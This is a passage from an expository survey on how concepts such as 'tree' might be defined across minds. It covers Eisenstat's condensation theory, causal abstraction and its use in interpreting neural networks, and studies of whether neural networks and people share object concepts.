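A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals H(X_B) for every set of givens. Eisenstat proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. First, each given must determine every latent variable tagged with it, as leaf 1 determines the summer, the species of tree A and the hole in that leaf. Second, the latent variables must form a hierarchy, in which any dependence between two of them comes from latent variables with wider sets of tags.

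Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the four leaves. Leaves 1 and 2, from tree A, each determine everything Alice has tagged with both, so that information is redundant over the two. Everything Bob has tagged with both leaves mediates between them, because his other notebooks can't link them. A mediator determines whatever is redundant, so Bob's shared notebooks determine Alice's. The same argument works in the other direction, and repeating it covers larger sets of leaves.

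The general theorem is that, for any set of givens, the latent variables whose tags include the whole set contain, taken together, the same information in both condensations. Individual latent variables can differ. Alice might record whether tree A is an oak, while Bob records whether it is "an oak after a dry summer or a maple after a wet one". Bob's notebook is also 1 bit long, and combining it with his notebook on the summer gives him the species. His store is as good as Alice's by Eisenstat's measure, even though his concept resembles "grue".

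So if Alice's goal is about oaks, it translates exactly into Bob's terms, but the translation may use more than one of his concepts.

### Condensations and natural latents

The four leaves have no exact natural latent. The summer is redundant over all of them, but it doesn't mediate, because leaves 1 and 2 also share a species. A latent variable that also includes both species does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because a leaf from tree A doesn't reveal the species of tree B. Wentworth and Lorell look for a single variable that covers all the observables, while Eisenstat allows separate variables for information that only some of them share.

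This could provide the layers that the earlier account of firs and oaks needed. Facts about trees in general would be tagged with every group of trees, while facts about firs would be tagged only with the groups of firs. Whether real trees fit this structure closely enough is an empirical question.

Unlike a natural latent, a condensation also keeps private details, such as the hole in leaf 1, because the store has to be complete.

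The two theories are otherwise closely related. Anyone with a natural latent can build a condensation by tagging it with every observable and giving each observable a private notebook for the rest. If the natural latent is approximate, the error at most doubles. Conversely, combining all the shared notebooks of a condensation gives a *weak* natural latent, which mediates between the observables, but determining it may take all of them except one. The summer and the two species form a weak natural latent, because any three of the leaves are enough to determine all of them. An ordinary natural latent appears wherever a group of observables has no smaller group sharing information that the rest lack. For leaves 1 and 2, it consists of the summer and the species of tree A.

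Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Both theories assume that the two agents have the same list of variables and assign them the same probabilities.

### When no perfect condensation exists

An ordinary question can make a perfect condensation impossible. Suppose visitors ask about the species of tree A, the species of tree B, and whether the two are the same. Each answer is 1 bit, and any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain 2 bits. But no two answers share any information, so anything recorded in a shared notebook would increase the amount visitors must read to answer some question.

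The clerks could write a separate notebook for each answer. This is optimal unless a visitor asks all three questions, in which case the clerk reads 3 bits where 2 would do. Alternatively, they could keep notebooks only for the two species and tag both with the question of whether the species match. Then the clerk reads 2 bits for a visitor who asks only that question, where 1 would do.

Which store is better depends on which of these visits is more common. When a perfect condensation exists, the frequency of the questions doesn't matter, because one store is optimal for all of them. Demski points out that perfect condensation sometimes can't be achieved even approximately, whereas practical codes can get very close to Shannon's limit.

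Loose correlations, such as the one between a tree's height and the thickness of its trunk, rule out a perfect shared notebook just as they rule out an exact natural latent.

Another difficulty arises in the version of the theory that uses strings of text instead of probabilities. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a long random string of bits, 70% of which are ones. Each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so knowing the percentage should save about 12% of the space. But a notebook for a single bit can't be shorter than one bit, so recording the percentage saves nothing. The clerks could save space by combining many bits in one notebook, but visitors who want only one bit would then have to read the rest. One possible remedy is for the most general notebook to supply probabilities for the others, so that a likely entry could count as shorter than one bit.

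### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring each observation alone to reveal every concept it bears on is too strict for most purposes. In a 2026 follow-up, *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat defines an *almost perfect* condensation, in which any large enough group of the observations relevant to a latent variable must nearly determine that variable and those with wider tags. The hierarchy need only hold approximately, and the number of latent variables must be limited.

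Eisenstat's example is a collection of biased dice. Each given is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice, and every die contributes to many of the givens. One sum reveals very little about either die, but many sums can reveal the bias of each die. The biases are the shared latent variables.

The latent variables of two almost perfect condensations should match one to one if no two shared latent variables in either condensation have nearly the same tags. Without that condition, a small set of latent variables in one condensation still determines each latent variable in the other. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but gives no full proofs and calls his definition somewhat arbitrary.

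*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) connects this definition to the original score. It splits the excess cost of a store into two parts:

score(B) − H(X_B) = dependence that the hierarchy fails to explain + H(latent variables read | X_B).

If the clerks record the summer separately for each tree, a visitor who asks about leaves 1 and 3 reads it twice, and the extra bit counts toward the first term. If they also record which of eight equally likely years tree A was planted in, answering any question about its leaves means reading 3 more bits. Those bits count toward the second term, because the year can't be worked out from the leaves.

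A store with a low excess score satisfies the almost perfect conditions, apart from the limit on the number of latent variables. The converse requires a stronger assumption about how much can be inferred from the givens, so a low excess score is the more demanding standard.

Trees are a hard case for the new definition. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the overall shape, with many points of the picture as tags, and another might describe a single branch. To distinguish the two concepts, the theory requires the overall shape to be clear even from points outside the branch. This holds for a twig but not for a major limb, because someone who hasn't seen the limb doesn't know the shape of the tree. The theory works best when the whole is much larger than its parts, and Eisenstat wants results for cases where it isn't.

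He suggests practising on a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One observer might summarise 1,000 steps by the walker's position after step 500, and another by the positions after steps 480 and 530. Neither summary is wrong, and no variable in one has an exact counterpart in the other, but the positions after steps 480 and 530 narrow down the position after step 500 quite well. Eisenstat thinks translating one variable into a few may be the best one can expect here. He asks whether the same is true of different renormalisation schemes for a magnet.

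### First tests on language models

Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no method for finding one. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the score to compare methods for finding concepts inside language models, which learn to predict text. The givens were the words at each position in a short passage. One method, a *sparse autoencoder*, represents the model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Kirchner used random directions as a control.

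Kirchner first planted seven yes-or-no concepts in artificial data. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving, well ahead of the other methods. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner allowed each method four features, and the sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each word, so it covered only a few of the words.

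These results suggest that the score rewards features whose form matches the concepts in the data. They don't show that good condensations agree, because Kirchner didn't compare the concepts that two high-scoring methods found. He also had to choose how to assign tags and reduced each feature to "on" or "off", which discarded much of its information.

### Who chooses the questions

The most serious worry about condensation is that a different list of questions produces different concepts. Kirchner ran into this with random passages from the web, where no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. The fifth word of one random passage has no particular connection with the fifth word of another, so this result doesn't show that the passages had no concepts in common. Kirchner suggests that givens based on grammar, such as noun phrases, might work better.

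Eisenstat avoids calling the givens "observables" partly because dividing experience into variables already imposes a way of thinking. Givens can even be concepts that people already have. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what different minds have in common without assuming that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't match this aim, because once the givens are fixed, it specifies conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

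The dependence on questions is less arbitrary than it seems. If Alice adds a question to her list and still has a perfect condensation, she can ignore the new question and have a perfect condensation of the old list. So by Eisenstat's theorem, her old givens must share the same information as before. Adding the question can only divide that information more finely.

For example, if the only givens were the two leaves from tree A, the summer and the species would have the same tags and belong in one notebook. The leaves from tree B separate them, because they share the summer with tree A's leaves but not the species. A further question can rule out Bob's strange concept. Suppose a sign on tree A gives its species, and visitors ask about the sign too. The sign contains no information about the summer, so a perfect store can't tag the summer notebook with the question about the sign. Bob must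 then record the species by itself, as Alice does.

This reply works only while a perfect condensation exists, and asking whether the two trees are the same species is enough to rule one out. The reply also gives no reason to ask one question rather than another. A timber merchant who asks only about each tree's species will have no notebook on the summer, so a goal to water the trees after dry summers would have nothing to refer to in the merchant's store.

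## Causal abstraction: objects as things one can act on

The timber merchant could also keep a notebook about the summer and still not know whether watering a tree helps it. Someone who sees wilted leaves can infer that the soil is dry, but propping up the leaves will not moisten the soil. An agent that wants healthy trees therefore has to know what happens when someone changes the soil, the leaves or the tree, as well as which facts go together. In theories of *causal abstraction*, a coarse description counts as good if it correctly predicts the effects of such changes.

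### Models that include actions

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and of background conditions determined outside the model. In a simple model of a garden, the weather determines whether the soil is moist, and the leaves are upright exactly when the soil is moist.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value and keeps the other equations unchanged. Propping up the leaves replaces the equation for the leaves, which cuts their link to the soil. Watering replaces the equation for the soil. The equation for the leaves still applies, so they recover.

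The notation do(...) marks an intervention. If the soil is moist half the time, then

P(moist | upright) = 1, but P(moist | do(upright)) = 0.5.

Entropy and mutual information describe only the first kind of probability. Two models can therefore assign the same probabilities to everything anyone has observed and still predict different effects of an action.

### Cholesterol and steering wheels

Doctors once thought that total cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recall that raising the total through diet increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. They attribute this to the total being the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. The result depends on which kind a diet raises.

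Suppose a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and everyone's cholesterol happens to be 70% LDL and 30% HDL. The score is then always 0.4 times total cholesterol, so no finer detail improves the prediction, as closure requires of a macrostate.

Someone with a total of 200, made up of 140 LDL and 60 HDL, has a risk of 80. A diet that raises the total to 220 should raise the risk to 88, but the risk becomes 100 if the extra 20 is all LDL and 60 if it is all HDL. Raising total cholesterol to 220 therefore has no definite effect on risk. Drug trials have cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects anyone, but the effect of raising the total would still be indefinite as long as LDL and HDL affected risk differently.

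Turning a car's steering wheel by 90 degrees, by contrast, is a well-defined action, because all the microscopic interventions that carry it out have the same coarse effect. The driver can use either hand, and the atoms in the wheel can be vibrating in any of countless ways. If the car's front wheels turn one degree for every fifteen degrees of the steering wheel, they turn by six degrees in every case.

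Rubenstein and colleagues turn this contrast into a definition. Let τ be the function that summarises detailed states as coarse ones, and let ω match each detailed intervention *i* with a coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model if, for every allowed *i*,

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))),

where X is the detailed state and Y the coarse one. In words, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening in the coarse model. For cholesterol, ω has to match both diets with "set the total to 220". The coarse model can give only one distribution of risk for that action, but the detailed model gives two.

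Under ω, every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, so that somebody could in principle carry it out. The match must preserve order too. Someone who removes one light bulb from a room can then remove a second, so the coarse version of the second step must not require undoing the first.

Sums and averages sometimes pass the test. Suppose a garden has two taps and four trees, and every litre from either tap adds 2 centimetres to the trees' combined growth, however unevenly the water spreads. Ten litres then add an average of 5 centimetres per tree, whether they come from one tap or both. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a litre from the second tap added only 1 centimetre, the effect of ten litres would depend on which tap they came from, so "ten litres" would be as ambiguous as total cholesterol.

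Whether a description passes also depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Total cholesterol would be a good causal variable if every possible diet raised LDL and HDL in the ratio 70 to 30. The angle of a steering wheel would not be a good one if drivers often cut through the steering column, because turning the wheel would then not always turn the car.

### Loopholes in the first definition

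*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that exact transformation is too easy to achieve. If a model of a tree and a model of a stock market each have only one possible set of background conditions, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions.

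That still leaves too much freedom in the choice of ω. Suppose that in one model a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, and experimenters may set only the switch. In a second model, the lamp and the switch are unconnected, and experimenters must always set both to the same position. If ω matches these two kinds of intervention, each model counts as a transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

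Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by deriving ω from τ. A detailed intervention leaves some set of detailed states possible, and τ maps these to a set of coarse states. If a coarse intervention leaves exactly that set possible, ω maps the detailed intervention to it. Otherwise the detailed intervention has no coarse counterpart.

A coarse model could also contain things that the detailed one does not. For example, it could include a variable for whether the ghosts are angry and a rule that trees wither when they are, as long as the ghosts are never angry in practice. Requiring every coarse state to summarise at least one detailed state prevents this. If no arrangement of atoms counts as "the ghosts are angry", the variable must be removed. This gives the kind of error Wentworth wanted for concepts with no referent, but only if τ cannot map some ordinary arrangement of atoms to "the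 ghosts are angry".

Beckers and Halpern call a model that meets these conditions a *τ-abstraction*. It is a *strong* abstraction if every intervention on the coarse variables also has a counterpart in the detailed model. Suppose someone counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 by 100 grid. Blackening the whole upper half blackens at least 2,500 pixels on the left, so nobody can set the two counts independently. The counts therefore form an abstraction but not a strong one. The crown and the southern side of a tree overlap in the same way.

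In the strictest version, *constructive* abstraction, the detailed variables divide into separate blocks, and each coarse variable depends on one block alone. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. To get from atoms to "this oak is alive", one would drop the atoms that have nothing to do with the oak, merge the rest into one variable, and merge its values into "alive" and "dead".

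Beckers and Halpern suspected that, given a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. Beckers and Halpern also expected most real mappings between levels to be only approximately correct, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends their definition to that case.

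### Fine and coarse variables in one model

All these definitions compare two separate models. Putting LDL, HDL and their total into one ordinary causal model is a problem because nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that can include variables from every level at once, even when some determine others.

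A factored space describes each possible state of the world by the values of several factors. Every variable, fine or coarse, is a function of the state. Two variables are *structurally independent* if no factor helps determine both. LDL and HDL cholesterol could be independent factors, but their total depends on both, so it is not structurally independent of either.

Suppose the factors are the species of trees A and B from the information desk. If each tree is equally likely to be an oak or a maple, learning A's species doesn't change the probability that the trees match. But A's species still partly determines whether they match, so the two are not structurally independent. This dependence shows up in the probabilities if tree B has a 60% chance of being an oak. The trees then match with probability 0.6 if A is an oak and 0.4 if A is a maple.

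Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. Structurally connected variables may therefore be independent by coincidence under some of these distributions, but not under all of them. Someone still has to choose the factors, and that choice is much of the problem in defining a tree.

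### Looking for an algorithm inside a network

Researchers rarely have complete access to a physical system, but they can read and change any number inside an artificial neural network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied Beckers and Halpern's definitions to such networks, with the network as the detailed model and an algorithm the network might implement as the coarse model.

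Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the method with a task from animal psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. For example, the answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon. It is no for two circles and a star with a moon. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

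To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers pick out the part of it that they think represents "the second pair match". They show the network two circles and two stars, but overwrite that part with the activity it had when the second pair was a star and a moon. The algorithm would now answer no, and the network passes the test if it does too. This kind of test is called an *interchange intervention*. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

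The relevant parts are easy to find in a network that Geiger and colleagues designed by hand. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together the two neurons represent whether the first pair match.

Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons. If one neuron holds *a* + *b* and another holds *a* − *b*, neither holds *a* alone, but rotating the axes recovers it. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on this task, which found no set of neurons that fitted the algorithm but did find a fit after a suitable rotation. Researchers find the rotation by training it to make the interchange interventions succeed.

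### A map from any network to any algorithm

The rotation is one example of an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-describes a layer of the network before the search for the algorithm begins. The definition of abstraction doesn't require this map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

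The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can, and that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and must have states that lead to every possible output. The network also needs enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that if every input leaves a layer in a different state, an unrestricted map can use that state to identify the input and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. When researchers swap one of those values, the new combination may match no state that the network has ever been in. The map can then translate it back into any unused state, including one that produces the required answer, so the map itself does the algorithm's computation.

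Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. With linear maps, the comparison algorithm fitted the early layers of a small network much better than the third, which might suggest where the network makes its comparisons. With flexible non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random, untrained connections.

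The results for language models were more striking. In one task, a model is given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose one. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so these experiments go beyond it.

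However, for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network did seem to contain the information.

They conclude that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but that if researchers allow all maps, finding an algorithm in a network shows nothing about the network.

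### Replies to the objection

Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have met this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, ordinary physical objects implement many kinds of computations. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have separate parts with the right causal relations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that even this requirement is not enough if the parts can be chosen freely.

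In a small circuit with an odd choice of parts, one component checks whether the first pair of objects match, and another works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No component checks the second pair separately, but the result of that check can be calculated from the two components, since the second pair match exactly when both components give the same output. The circuit therefore implements the three-step algorithm under a suitable map. To change "the first pair match" without changing "the second pair match", an experimenter has to alter both components together.

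Geiger and colleagues accept that this counts as implementation, because someone who knows the map can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they say that not every implementation *explains* what a system does. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces because they compare the two comparisons, we expect them to succeed with arrows too. An explanation should support predictions like this about new cases, and a contrived map usually won't.

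Sutter and colleagues' own data support this reply. A map they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle altered tasks, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

Requiring linear maps is a less satisfactory answer. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some such maps link causally unrelated features inside a network to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even an exact match shows only that two models give matching results under corresponding interventions, not where the detailed model represents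 each coarse variable.

Testing a map on new cases is the stronger reply, because it can expose a bad map of either kind. But it gives evidence only about cases similar to those tested. Sutter and colleagues also note that their non-linear maps did generalise to new inputs of the same type.

### Finding "tree" in a physical state

The theorem concerns layered networks, so it doesn't apply directly to a garden. But the danger is similar, because a physical state contains far more detail from which to build a contrived map. Someone could "find" a living oak in a heap of gravel by matching "water the oak" with an elaborate rearrangement of the stones, much as Putnam could make a theory about trees true of a pond. Requiring "water the oak" to mean pouring real water would not rule out such maps, because someone could label wet gravel "healthy oak" and dry gravel "wilting oak". The map would start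 to fail when someone pruned the "oak" or waited for acorns, unless its inventor kept adding new labels.

A definition of "tree" therefore needs both the consistency condition and a limit on which maps are allowed. One plausible limit is that the map must pick out a connected region of space and apply the same rule to every tree and every action, including trees and actions that were not used to construct it. No one has shown which limit is right. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and one can use the framework only to test a coarse model that somebody has already proposed.

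Even with a sensible map, "tree" is an adequate variable for some purposes but not others. Poisoning an oak and felling it both change "alive" to "dead", and either way the oak produces no more acorns. But a poisoned trunk may stand for years and shelter woodpeckers, while felling leaves only a stump. For someone who cares about woodpeckers, "kill the tree" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol", so their model needs another variable for whether the trunk is standing.

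Interventions help with the thief who covers the camera with a photograph. Covering the lens affects what the camera shows but not whether the diamond is there. A causal model that includes this action can distinguish the diamond from its image, however rare the action is, but the designers still have to think of including it. If they check a definition of "tree" only against watering, pruning and felling, they will not know what it implies for a machine that can take an oak apart and rebuild it molecule by molecule.

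## Whether neural networks form the same object concepts as humans

A machine that could rebuild an oak molecule by molecule might represent it only as molecules and have no variable for "tree". Wentworth thinks this unlikely, because he expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold for capable AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the internal ontologies of AI systems to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. Wentworth writes that if he changed his mind on this point, the rest of his views on AI would look much like Yudkowsky's.

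### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about

Readers of the essay discussed an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, as patterns in the fields, but the AI never uses the concept of a person to calculate anything. To give it a goal about people, someone would have to specify people in terms of fields.

One reader objected that such an AI could still learn what people mean by a word like "company" by predicting how they would answer questions about it. But an AI that only predicts people's answers is the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

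Yudkowsky's own position, in a comment on the essay, is less extreme. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the concept helps with pure prediction. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones less well when they concern what one can do with things, and least well when they depend on the AI's own workings. For example, people call something "easy to understand" if it takes them little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Wentworth later agreed that an AI would not use this concept the way people do, though it might need the concept to predict people.

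Trees are near the predictive end of Yudkowsky's scale. Cars are further from that end, because much of what makes something a car is what people can do with it. Experiments on everyday objects therefore mostly test the concepts that Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about least.

### Measuring whether two networks agree

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers call its *representation* of the input. Comparing two networks' vectors directly is useless, because the networks may use lists of different lengths and arrange the information differently. Researchers instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. A common measure of the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* is the inner product of their vectors,

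K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

which is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

Suppose two networks process pictures of an oak, a pine, a car and a truck. In the first, the oak's similarity is 0.9 to the pine and 0.1 to the car. In the second, these similarities are 0.6 and 0.5. If the truck is also less similar to the oak than the pine is, the pine is the oak's nearest neighbour in both networks, but it is closer than the car by a much larger margin in the first.

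The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score measures only the first kind of agreement. It is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the complete tables of similarities after subtracting the averages. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional. Both measures can also compare a network that processes only pictures with one that processes only text, as long as each picture has a caption.

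### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses such measures to argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should arrive at similar representations.

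Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, grouped by their performance on a range of visual tasks. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another than weak models were. They then used Wikipedia pictures and captions to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures.

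One proposed explanation for why neural networks converge on similar representations is that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so capable models have fewer options. Networks with different sensors may never agree completely, however, because touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Later researchers found that some of the apparent agreement came from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA tends to rise with the length of the vectors, even when the vectors are unrelated. A long random vector is far more similar to itself than to any other vector, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. For random vectors, the score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is the length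 of the vectors. With 1,024 inputs and vectors of length 4,096, unrelated networks would score about 0.8.

Deeper networks have another advantage because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers make a high match by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeating the entire comparison many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

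(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if this is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

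In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted the links each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more.

You and colleagues then gave full credit for a shared neighbour or link only if its length also matched. When a 1% mismatch in length removed about 63% of the credit, the scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. Any stricter test would lower the scores, but the tendency of more capable models to agree more also weakened.

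For a concept such as "tree", agreement about neighbours may matter more than agreement about distances, because it groups oaks with pines and cars with trucks. Distances could matter at the edges of the category, where two networks that agree on which trees a banana plant most resembles may still disagree on whether it is close enough to count as a tree.

Networks can also perform almost equally well without having the same representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. Their average accuracies afterward were 98.6% and 98.5%, but their representations still differed, and they gave different answers for almost 3% of the inputs.

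### Translating between networks without a dictionary

A similarity score can show that two networks have something in common without providing a way to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator between models that turn passages of text into vectors. They gave it one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages, so it never received the same passage in both forms.

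Like de Blanc's procedure for two small ontologies, the method learns maps in both directions such that translating a vector there and back nearly recovers the original. The maps are also trained to preserve the similarities between passages. Another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network cannot tell from genuine ones.

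To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closer to the correct passage than to any of 8,191 others. They report 20 translations among five text models. Six were easy because the unchanged vector already identified the correct passage at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, the unchanged vector almost never identified the correct passage, but the translated one did between 82% and 100% of the time.

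These passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers as the training data. On medical records, the success rate for one pair of models fell from 84% to 1%. The correct record still ranked about 1,400th on average, far better than the 4,096th expected from guessing, but that would be of little use for identifying a particular patient.

This is the most direct evidence that two networks' representations can share enough structure for a translation between them to be learned. But all five models learn from text and have the same kind of task, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to such cases. Translating the vectors for whole passages also doesn't show which part of a vector, if any, stands for "tree".

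### Comparing networks with people

Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people in 2025 by asking which of three objects was the odd one out. Given a horse, a car and a carrot, someone thinking of living things will pick the car, while someone thinking of transport will pick the carrot. Many such choices reveal which properties a person or a model uses to group things.

The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from words, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which worked from pictures. They could summarise each model's choices with 66 properties, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or food. The models grouped objects much as people do, though not identically.

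*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models group items. It used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, which people had sorted into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. An algorithm clustered the models' internal vectors for these items, and the researchers measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

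Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. A BERT model with 340 million parameters reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger, so size was not decisive. Agreement was much weaker on how typical an item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, but for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also report that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by

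I(X; C) + β · distortion,

where I(X; C) is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better. They suggest that people accept less efficient categories in return for richer and more flexible ones.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Zaslavsky and colleagues that human colour names are close to the best possible compromise between complexity and accuracy. The results may differ because the studies measure error differently. The colour study used a model of human vision, while distortion here depends on distances between vectors. The clustering algorithm chooses groups that reduce those distances, which gives its clusters an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons.

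Human and machine categories can also differ on cases that few people would think to test. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before their values can be aligned. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked models questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" A model may answer "Is a car a vehicle?" correctly by recalling its training data, but that data is unlikely to cover whether olives are vehicles.

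Some models put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing, and counted things that are not weapons as weapons. They also classed several vegetables as fruit, which is less clearly a mistake, because botanists class cucumbers as fruit too. According to Rane and colleagues, these differences also lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks. A system that protected every "vehicle" would also protect words if it counted them as vehicles.

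Broad categories seem to cause trouble for vision models too. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that a system that can identify hundreds of car makes and models may miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane. Models and people can also differ on narrower categories. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* compared the examples that people and language models gave for 187 concrete Italian words, such as "grizzly bear" for "bear", and found low agreement.

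### Teaching a network a new word

Children can learn a word from a few examples, which Wentworth and Lorell take as evidence that the children already have most of the concept. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) describes a similar test on neural networks, in which agents learn made-up words for pictures while their vision network stays fixed. The agents easily learned words for categories that the network already grouped together, and words for several closely related categories. When a word covered categories that were far apart, their performance approached chance. Such a word, like "grue" for people, does not fit the groupings the learner starts with.

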